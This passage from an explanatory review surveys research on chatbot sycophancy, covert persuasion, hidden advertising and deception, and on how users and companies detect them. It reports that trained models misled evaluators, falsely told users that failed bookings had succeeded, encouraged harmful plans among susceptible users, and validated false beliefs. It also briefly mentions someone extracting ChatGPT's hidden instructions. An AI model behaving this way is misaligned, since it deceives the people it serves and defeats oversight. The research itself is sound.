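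Someone who experienced this would find it hard to trace to flattery and might conclude instead that their friends had become worse listeners. The study didn't test whether participants made this mistake, but a gradual change in how other people seem is much harder to notice than a change of mind during one conversation.

Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group did not become measurably less humble about their own views, more certain of them, or more likely to rate themselves above the average person. The result for self-ratings contrasts with Rathje and colleagues' finding.

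The older research on flattery did not establish whether regular users would become harder to flatter as they learned a chatbot's habits. There was little sign of this over three weeks of use. People in the sycophantic group felt increasingly understood over the 12 conversations, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one to the next. This feeling also grew in the neutral group, but more slowly.

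### Missing the flattery and not minding it

People may rate a sycophantic chatbot highly because they don't notice its flattery, or because they notice and enjoy it. Both groups would report high trust and satisfaction and say they would come back, so the ratings in the *Science* paper and in Naveed and Fain's study can't distinguish them. Neither can the finding that people felt more understood. To tell the groups apart, researchers also need to ask participants what the chatbot did.

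The political experiments did this in part, and their results suggest that people didn't notice the sycophantic chatbot was one-sided. They called it unbiased, whereas if they had noticed and simply liked it, they could have called it biased and still preferred it. Sun and Wang's results for quiet agreement suggest the same, because people found the chatbot that agreed in a neutral style more authentic than the one that gave both sides.

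But people do notice some flattery. At the end of the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the answers matched the chatbot's instructions. Each participant had used only one chatbot, so they could tell without comparing it with another. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, nearly 600 people across two studies read conversations between a chatbot and someone else. They rated chatbots instructed to flatter higher on uncritical agreement and eagerness to please than chatbots instructed to challenge. However, these readers weren't the ones being flattered, and the questionnaire drew their attention to the flattery.

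Users can also notice that a chatbot is supportive without realizing that its support is unwarranted. Someone may accurately report "it validated me a lot" but believe they deserved the validation, and so not recognize it as sycophancy. The participant who credited the chatbot's agreement to good arguments made this kind of mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment with three unlabeled chatbots provides the clearest sign that some people notice flattery and don't mind it. Most people chose the sycophantic chatbot, often saying that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that theirs gave the most objective advice. The first group apparently wanted something other than objectivity, but they may not have agreed with the second group that the challenging chatbot was more objective. To show that they noticed the flattery and didn't mind it,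 the researchers would have needed each person to rate the objectivity of all three chatbots before choosing one.

Some people notice flattery and dislike it, such as the 26 skeptics in Sun and Wang's experiment. The participants who gave Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot lower ratings are another example, if they recognized why they liked it less. There was also weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. These results probably differ from those in the *Science* paper because the comparisons were different. Participants in the *Science* paper preferred approval to blame, while Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred ordinary sycophancy to more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer about as much validation as users want.

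A simple experiment could test whether people prefer a sycophantic chatbot because they don't notice the flattery or because they notice it and like it. Researchers could let people choose between a sycophantic and a neutral chatbot, tell them which was which, and let them choose again. Only people who had missed the flattery would have a new reason to switch. Cheng, Lee and colleagues expect some preferences to change, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere.

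## Experiments on deception and covert influence

Chatbots can also mislead people without flattering them. A chatbot might recommend a book because the publisher paid for the recommendation, or falsely report that it has booked a flight. In several experiments, researchers gave an AI system an aim hidden from users, then measured how much it influenced those users and examined what they noticed. Older research on how well people detect each other's lies provides a baseline.

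### Lies told by people

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, based on a brief encounter and without special equipment or training. Usually half of the statements were lies, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The judges averaged 54%, correctly classifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

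Judges correctly flag 47% of lies and wrongly flag 39% of true statements, so d′ is about 0.2. If one statement in ten were a lie, about 12% of a typical judge's accusations would be correct, compared with 10% for accusing people at random. Bond and DePaulo note that this slight ability still counts as a medium-sized effect in social psychology because judges differ so little from one another.

One problem is that people look for the wrong signs. The communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. But most everyday lies cause little anxiety, and honest people who badly want to be believed can look deceptive.

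People also seldom look for lies. According to Levine's truth-default theory, they presume that others are honest, which makes communication efficient and is usually correct. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) explains that people become suspicious only after a strong trigger, such as a hidden goal coming to light, an inconsistency or a warning from someone else. In the experiments, the trigger was the researchers' request that judges look for lies. In everyday conversation, the judges would probably have caught fewer than 47% of the lies.

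A chatbot has no face or voice, so users can't see or hear signs of nervousness. This may barely reduce their accuracy, since nervous behavior is a poor guide to deception, but it removes one thing that makes people suspicious. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59), and chatbots usually write fluently. Motives are also harder to see. A shopper knows that a salesperson may earn a commission, but a chatbot user may not know who benefits from its advice. The remaining triggers for suspicion are contradictions, statements the user knows to be false, and warnings from other people.

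Better methods for detecting human lies are around 70% accurate, according to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, but many require a skilled interview or careful scoring of a transcript. A simpler method, checking how detailed a statement is, would probably fail with a chatbot, which can produce any amount of detail, true or false.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

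In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. For one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the other, that it is bad.

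People who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote unaided to argue the assistant's side in their posts. Their opinions in a later survey also shifted. Of those whose assistant was favorable to social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant had the opposite effect, and both effects were about 0.2 standard deviations.

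Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. Among people who shared the assistant's opinion, 10% said no, compared with 30% of people who held the opposite opinion. More than half of the second group called the suggestions balanced. A sycophantic chatbot takes the user's side, so the 10% is probably the better guide to how many people would notice one-sided agreement. But nobody in the experiment used a balanced assistant, so the results don't show how often people would wrongly call one unbalanced. The researchers also relied on people's memory of their earlier opinions, and the assistant had already slightly influenced that memory.

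About 34% of people who shared the assistant's opinion, and 20% of those who didn't, said it had inspired or changed their argument. The researchers conclude that people were often unaware of its influence. This is likely, but the comparison between groups shows only that the assistant influenced some people. It doesn't identify them, so it can't establish how often people were influenced without knowing it. The assistant could have caused the rise from 35% to 45% by changing the answers of just one person in ten, so many of those who denied any influence may have been right.

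*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports the results of two further experiments, published in March 2026 by several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. An assistant that favored testing moved its users' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote unaided. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its words. Reading the assistant's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on another group, so the information alone doesn't seem to explain the shift.

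In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Their opinions again moved toward the assistant's side. Most participants called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterward. Neither warning reduced the shift. The study could have missed a small benefit because its 1,097 participants were spread over several groups and four topics, but the team had expected a clear benefit because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

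One possible reason is that people who have written an argument infer from their own words that they believe it. Another is that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily when they later answer the survey. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments can't separate such explanations. If either is right, though, people could recognize the slant and still change their opinion, as people in Fogg and Nass's experiment did even when they knew that a computer's praise was baseless.

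### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Unlike a writing assistant that finishes people's sentences, a chatbot can ask about their needs and answer their objections. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with one of three chatbots. Some participants chose between products, and others decided how to handle emotional problems such as a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that encouraged dependence or a response that involved blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

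One chatbot had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden aim of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative chatbot, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative chatbots. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the helpful one, but the gap is large with either figure.

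The researchers asked for feedback without mentioning ulterior motives, and some participants brought them up anyway.

| Decision | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These percentages are low partly because nobody asked people about their suspicions, and some may not have mentioned them. Almost nobody suspected the helpful chatbot, a useful comparison that few of these studies include. In the emotional scenarios, however, the differences between the chatbots could easily be due to chance.

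The tactics didn't lead more people to harmful choices, but they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, about 11 people mentioned a motive when the chatbot used the tactics and about 5 when it didn't, though these numbers are too small to be conclusive. Most people found the manipulative chatbots helpful in both kinds of scenario.

The tactics were mostly pleasant. In the emotional scenarios, 46% of the third chatbot's responses were meant to make the user feel good, while 5% used guilt. Some of its other responses reassured users and reinforced what they already thought, which is close to sycophancy. A person who expects manipulation to feel like pressure could easily miss these tactics.

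Counting a chatbot's manipulative tactics may not show how much harm it does either. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants either discussed public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, or read one-sided information cards. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and others had only the goal and instructions not to deceive. How often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed participants' beliefs and behavior. Learning to spot the tactics would therefore not necessarily make users safer.

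Sabour and colleagues' scenarios were imaginary, so a bad choice had no consequences for participants. People might be more careful with their own money, although time pressure and stress can also make them less careful in real decisions.

### Advertisements inside the answer

Advertising gives chatbot companies a reason to steer users. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* describes ads in Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. An ad beside an answer is fairly easy to recognize, but researchers have also tested ads that form part of the answer.

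Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that recommended products in its responses, based on the topic and what it had inferred about the user. The 179 participants did tasks such as planning a trip, using a version with no ads, unlabeled ads or ads with a "Sponsored" label. In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% noticed products or brands, but fewer realized these were ads. One participant said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of the participants shown the label said they hadn't noticed it.

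People rated unlabeled ads from the stronger of two models as more credible and helpful than its ordinary answers. Some thought the advertising links were sources, so they took evidence of advertising as a sign of quality, much as users can mistake flattery for a fair assessment. Others with more experience of chatbots recognized the ads at once because chatbots didn't usually recommend products this way, a clue that would disappear if advertising became normal.

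*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how such promotion affects people's choices. In the study, 2,012 frequent readers picked an e-book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A fifth of the books were chosen at random to be sponsored, so they were on average no better or worse than the rest. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored.

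| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

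The last column gives people who noticed no bias an accuracy of zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% noticed bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, and 14.6% in the one told to hide its aim. Those who did notice were usually right about which books the chatbot had favored (80% and 68% accuracy).

The published figures imply that about 10% of people also reported bias when the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. If we treat that 10% as a rough false-alarm rate, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.5 for the openly persuasive chatbot and 0.2 for the one that hid its aim. The second figure is about the same as people's sensitivity to lies told by other people. True sensitivity may be somewhat higher, because the neutral chatbot also favored sponsored books by showing them first.

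Hiding the promotion reduced the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61% to 41%, so advertisers have some reason not to hide their influence too well. The labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people who saw a label may not have considered it when judging whether the chatbot was biased.

People could swap their book for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot. It fell by that much even among people who had seen the labels, so they had apparently not learned everything they wanted to know from them. But most people who had kept their book still wanted it. Promoting books at random does little harm,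 but people might regret their choice more if advertisers used the same methods to sell a poor insurance policy.

### Training that makes errors harder to catch

In all of these experiments, researchers instructed the AI system to steer people. Training on human approval can produce misleading answers without that instruction. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared small language models before and after this training.

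In one task, Wen and colleagues showed 35 people a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. Participants had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right and earned a bonus if they judged correctly. The researchers trained the model in two ways, with one reward based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences that people had expressed in a public comparison of chatbots. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. To imitate how people check programs, the reward for this task required a program to pass only two simple tests.

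Training the models raised people's approval of the output by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely made the output more correct. People also became worse at catching errors. On the reading task, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training with the first reward and 65.1% afterward. With the second reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. On the programming task, acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18 percentage points.

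The trained models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence and subtly fallacious arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and had fewer of the errors people usually check for. Similarly, in the imaginary woman's conversation about vaccines, selective facts were harder to recognize than crude agreement.

The evaluators were alert and had a financial reason to find errors, so inattention is a poor explanation for the errors they missed. Time probably mattered more, because the passages were much too long to read carefully in three minutes. People with an hour might have caught more, but chatbot users rarely spend that long checking an answer. The models were much smaller than current chatbots, and only ten people judged the programs. The wrong answers weren't sycophantic, since they didn't repeat the evaluators' opinions, but both problems can come from rewarding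 answers people approve of.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar problem with advice about purchases. They trained models on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of each conversation. Satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases fell. In one example, a customer wanted an 8K television. The trained model falsely said that two of the options had 8K resolution, and the customer would have found out only after buying one.

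Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer a likely outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating. Models trained this way gave more truthful advice, and in a study with real people they improved both participants' satisfaction and the value of their choices. The outcome gave the simulated customer evidence that even a close reading of the chat could not, such as the television's resolution.

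### Harm that most users never see

Users differ in which answers they reward, and a model can learn to treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had models talk to simulated users, who gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. After every round, they trained the model on these ratings and had it talk to more users.

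In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers first had every user reward encouragement, and within a few rounds the model was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. They then made most users reward good advice, but a small group they called "gameable" still rewarded encouragement. These users' descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist.

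Even when gameable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the descriptions didn't state that the users were gullible, so it could learn to use other clues. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model scored about the same as before the training.

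Neither group of users would have helped much in checking this model. The 98% saw nothing wrong in their own conversations, and the other 2% liked the answers they got and rated them highly. Someone who read conversations from both groups could notice the problem. Reading one conversation from each of 150 randomly chosen users would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2%. In practice, a reader would need a much larger sample, because most conversations with a general chatbot don't involve a harmful temptation.

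In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false reports, but the first model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveler would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but could easily mistake a question about the weather for considerate advice.

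No real people took part, and another language model supplied the simulated users' ratings. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small share of real users reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. The experiments show that training can produce such targeting, but not that any company's chatbot does it. Wen and colleagues' results with real evaluators make the general problem more credible, though their models couldn't single anyone out because they had no information about who was judging them.

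### What one conversation can show

Sycophancy, deception and manipulation leave different evidence. The table compares simple cases of each, though one answer can involve all three.

| Behavior | What the user can see | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | An answer that matches their own view | Asking again from the opposite side |
| A false report, such as a booking that failed | A plausible statement | An outside fact, such as the airline's records |
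| Hidden promotion or a fixed slant | A recommendation or argument that may be true | Comparing answers given to many people |
| Manipulation of susceptible users | Support that they may welcome | Comparing their answers with other people's |

Sycophantic agreement is the easiest of these for one person to test, because the answers change too much when the user asks again from the opposite side. That test wouldn't expose hidden advertising. The chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment would have promoted the same books however a reader phrased the request, and consistent advice can look honest. People on both sides of the standardized testing debate can detect a writing assistant's fixed slant in favor of testing by comparing its suggestions, but someone who uses it alone sees only a few arguments, each of which might be reasonable.

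A fixed slant can also have a large combined effect even if it barely changes any one person's mind. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* warns that if many people use the same biased model, a population's position on a policy could shift. Sycophantic answers would push people in different directions, so their effects on average opinion could partly cancel out, even as they made individuals surer of themselves.

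Deception is sometimes easier to expose than flattery or covert influence. A user who has a reason to check a booking can call the airline and learn that it doesn't exist, but no single fact proves that a book recommendation was paid for. Deception that uses only true statements is harder to expose, because every fact the user checks will be correct. ProMarket makes a similar point about shopping chatbots, which can steer people toward more expensive products through what they show and how they describe it, without making a false claim.

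Manipulation aimed at susceptible people is the hardest for ordinary users to find. A skeptical person who tests the chatbot will get the answers it gives to skeptical people. To see the manipulation, they would have to know which weakness to imitate and write convincingly as someone lonely or dependent. A relative who reads the conversation might recognize the harm without comparing it to other conversations if the chatbot openly encouraged drug use, but probably not if it only left out a risk. The company can compare conversations across millions of users, but users usually see only their own.

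## Ratings, complaints and reports from users of deployed chatbots

A company that runs a chatbot can see far more conversations than any user, but it relies on users to tell it which answers were bad. Users press thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two answers, complain online or stop using the product. In April 2025, these signals conflicted over an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

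### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers on different qualities such as accuracy, safety or users' approval. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings ChatGPT users give to answers. It also included changes to memory and more recent data.

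Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs signal probably contributed to the flattery, but no one knows how much because several things changed at once.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new model and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like the update.

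Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who chat with each new model before launch, said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and they worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favorable figures and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. Over the weekend, OpenAI monitored how people used the model and what they said about it. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

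*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the public complaints. Some users found the new model annoying, but others posted conversations in which it encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. Some users made up absurd or dangerous prompts to see how far the model would go in agreeing with them. Dai and colleagues date the update and the first complaints to the third week of April, several days earlier than OpenAI does, so users may have been complaining for longer than one weekend.

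OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, so the many users who noticed the flattery did so without a warning or a question from a researcher. This is better evidence that users can recognize flattery than most experiments provide. But the flattery was unusually crude, and these users could compare it with ChatGPT's behavior the week before.

### Catching the flattery and helping to cause it

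OpenAI withdrew an update within days, although it had passed every formal check. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and Dai and colleagues call users' feedback essential to the reversal. On this view, user oversight worked, since the public caught what the company had missed.

User complaints may be only part of the reason for the rollback, though. OpenAI also mentions internal signals and doesn't say how much the complaints influenced its decision. Its expert testers had already sensed a problem, and the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The day before the rollback, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behavior contradicted the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI therefore already had a rule against flattery, and the complaints showed how badly the model was breaking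 it.

The episode is also evidence against relying on users to catch sycophancy. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped make the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI then released the update because trial users liked it. If the company had relied only on its expert testers, it might have stopped the update.

Ratings can rise even while many users complain, because the two measure different things. A thumbs-up usually records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, and the company averages these reactions across everyone who rates. A public complaint comes from someone who disliked the behavior enough to write about it. Suppose an update pleases three more raters in every hundred but alarms one in a thousand. The alarmed people can lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so it still rises by almost three points. Among 500 million users, the same share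 would be 500,000 alarmed people.

OpenAI's remedies partly reflect this. It promised to test for sycophancy, to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions, and to block a launch over bad behavior even when an A/B test looks good. It also planned a voluntary trial phase for users who want to give detailed feedback. They might notice more than ordinary users, but they could miss what a less attentive or more vulnerable person would experience.

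### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model for most users. Many protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts about losing the freedom to choose a model were more likely to frame the protest as a matter of users' rights.

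The protest continued for months. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its conversational style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equal replacement (a post could count toward two reasons).

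OpenAI had already withdrawn the April update, so these users weren't asking for that version. Neither study had a category for flattery, so the posts don't show how many people valued GPT-4o for agreeing with them. "It understood me" could refer to a perceptive answer or a sycophantic one. OpenAI had listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some users found the newer models "cold" and "robotic". It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal.

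Complaints can therefore push a company to make its chatbot more agreeable or less. They can also come from a very small group. In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT weekly, so Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to about one for every 80,000 users. Those accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so a company that counted posts instead of people would overestimate how widespread the feeling was.

The number of complaints didn't determine the outcome either. OpenAI gave in to the protest in August but retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, around the time Wu's daily count of posts peaked.

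### What people's choices reward

The thumbs signal was new in April 2025, but companies had long trained chatbots on people's choices between answers. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues published the first analysis of such choices and found that they favored answers matching the user's views. The researchers also tested choices between truth and flattery, using 266 common misconceptions. A preference model, which scores answers during training, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Paid workers also tended to choose explained corrections over sycophantic answers, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

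The workers didn't necessarily believe the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up. They were judging an answer to someone else, which should have made flattery easier to resist. Their difficulty with the hardest cases suggests that even raters who aren't being flattered need to know the subject to recognize flattery.

A newer analysis finds a weaker lean toward agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices. In HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, paid workers pick the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask a question, see answers usually from two different models, and vote for the better one. For Community Alignment, researchers recruited people in five countries to capture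 a range of values.

A language model scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The table compares the answers people preferred with the alternatives.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
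| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Much of this agreement was deserved. In Chatbot Arena, voters leaned toward the more agreeable answer by 14.2 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or other people. For these invalid claims, the lean was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

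This may be because Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. If so, it would resemble the older finding that people judge flattery more kindly when it is about them. But the collections also differ in their questions, models and instructions. The comparison also doesn't control for answer quality, so voters may sometimes have picked a more agreeable answer because it was clearer or more complete.

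Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. A modest preference for agreement can still matter, since Shapira and colleagues showed that training can amplify it. When people choose responses that rightly agree with them, those choices could also teach a model to agree in general, because "agree with the user" is easier to learn than "agree with the user when the user is right".

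Flattery can also come from automated grading, so better ratings from users would not necessarily remove it. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect. Among values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

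### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

The votes and comparisons concern single answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how people rate whole conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that may be harming them. The study searched for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could give the user false beliefs or in which the user leaves moral judgments or important personal decisions to the chatbot.

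The researchers had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 and did not read them themselves. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Sycophantic validation was the most common way beliefs could become distorted, well ahead of invented facts. In some conversations, Claude responded to stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED", treating ordinary coincidences as proof. Users typically asked for validation, received it and built on it. They rarely tested their ideas against reality.

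The researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds and similar across subjects, so it doesn't seem to come only from people rating personal conversations more generously.

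The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief still had above-average ratings. Most of these users continued to express the belief, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Someone who believes that a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them has good reason to rate the conversation highly.

Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted judgments that conflicted with those values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users recognized that they had been influenced, which is rare in the experiments, but only after a bad outcome had made it obvious. The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers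 identified many of these conversations by the users' expressions of regret.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more candid chatbot. In most cases, the study measures only potential harm, and a user who asks for a script for a difficult phone call may simply want one. Still, it would be odd for users to rate these conversations higher than usual if they generally recognized and disliked the flattery.

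The bias toward disempowering answers in users' ratings may weaken before it reaches a trained model. The researchers tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies. For each prompt, they selected the answer the model scored highest out of as many as 32. Compared with picking at random, this didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. The preference model thus didn't show the strong bias that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it didn't reduce the behavior much either.

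Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also don't record what the user was trying to do. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that collects the user's purpose, a note on how the conversation went, a rating and the full transcript. In a two-week trial, 26 students submitted 206 reports about ChatGPT. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, yet in 23.1% of the conversations the researchers analyzed, the ratings or notes indicated that the student hadn't achieved their goal.

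Reports like these reveal failures that a high average rating hides, but they probably reveal little sycophancy. Ojewale and colleagues counted a failure only when the student's own rating or note pointed to one, so they would miss a case where a student received warm praise for a flawed essay plan and reported a complete success.

### Users as auditors

Users can do more than rate answers. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied 15 cases in which ordinary users detected and investigated harmful behavior in systems they used every day, including biased translations, offensive photo labels and hidden reviews. These audits begin when someone notices a problem and tells others. They form theories and test the system, and in the best case somebody fixes the problem, but many audits end before that.

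A white researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's cropping algorithm showed only the researcher. Other users uploaded their own pictures to test whether the algorithm favored white faces, and compared and challenged each other's results. Twitter had tested the algorithm for bias beforehand, but not in the ways people then used it.

People didn't need technical knowledge to question how a site worked. Small-business owners investigated whether the review site Yelp hid good reviews of companies that didn't buy its advertising, and the dispute led to lawsuits. Travelers noticed that hotel scores on Booking.com didn't match what they expected, even though the site gave them few ways to talk to each other.

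These cases show that users can find problems experts miss, but not how often they do. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so audits that attracted no attention would be missing. The collection also leaves out most suspicions that turned out to be wrong, so it can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

The complaints about GPT-4o fit the same pattern. Anyone could give ChatGPT a terrible idea, watch it respond with enthusiasm and post the result, just as anyone could upload a picture to Twitter. According to Fortune, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's hidden instructions before and after the rollback and compared them. But users would find it much harder to audit mild praise for a real business plan, because others would have to read the plan and agree on how good it was before judging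 whether the praise was excessive.

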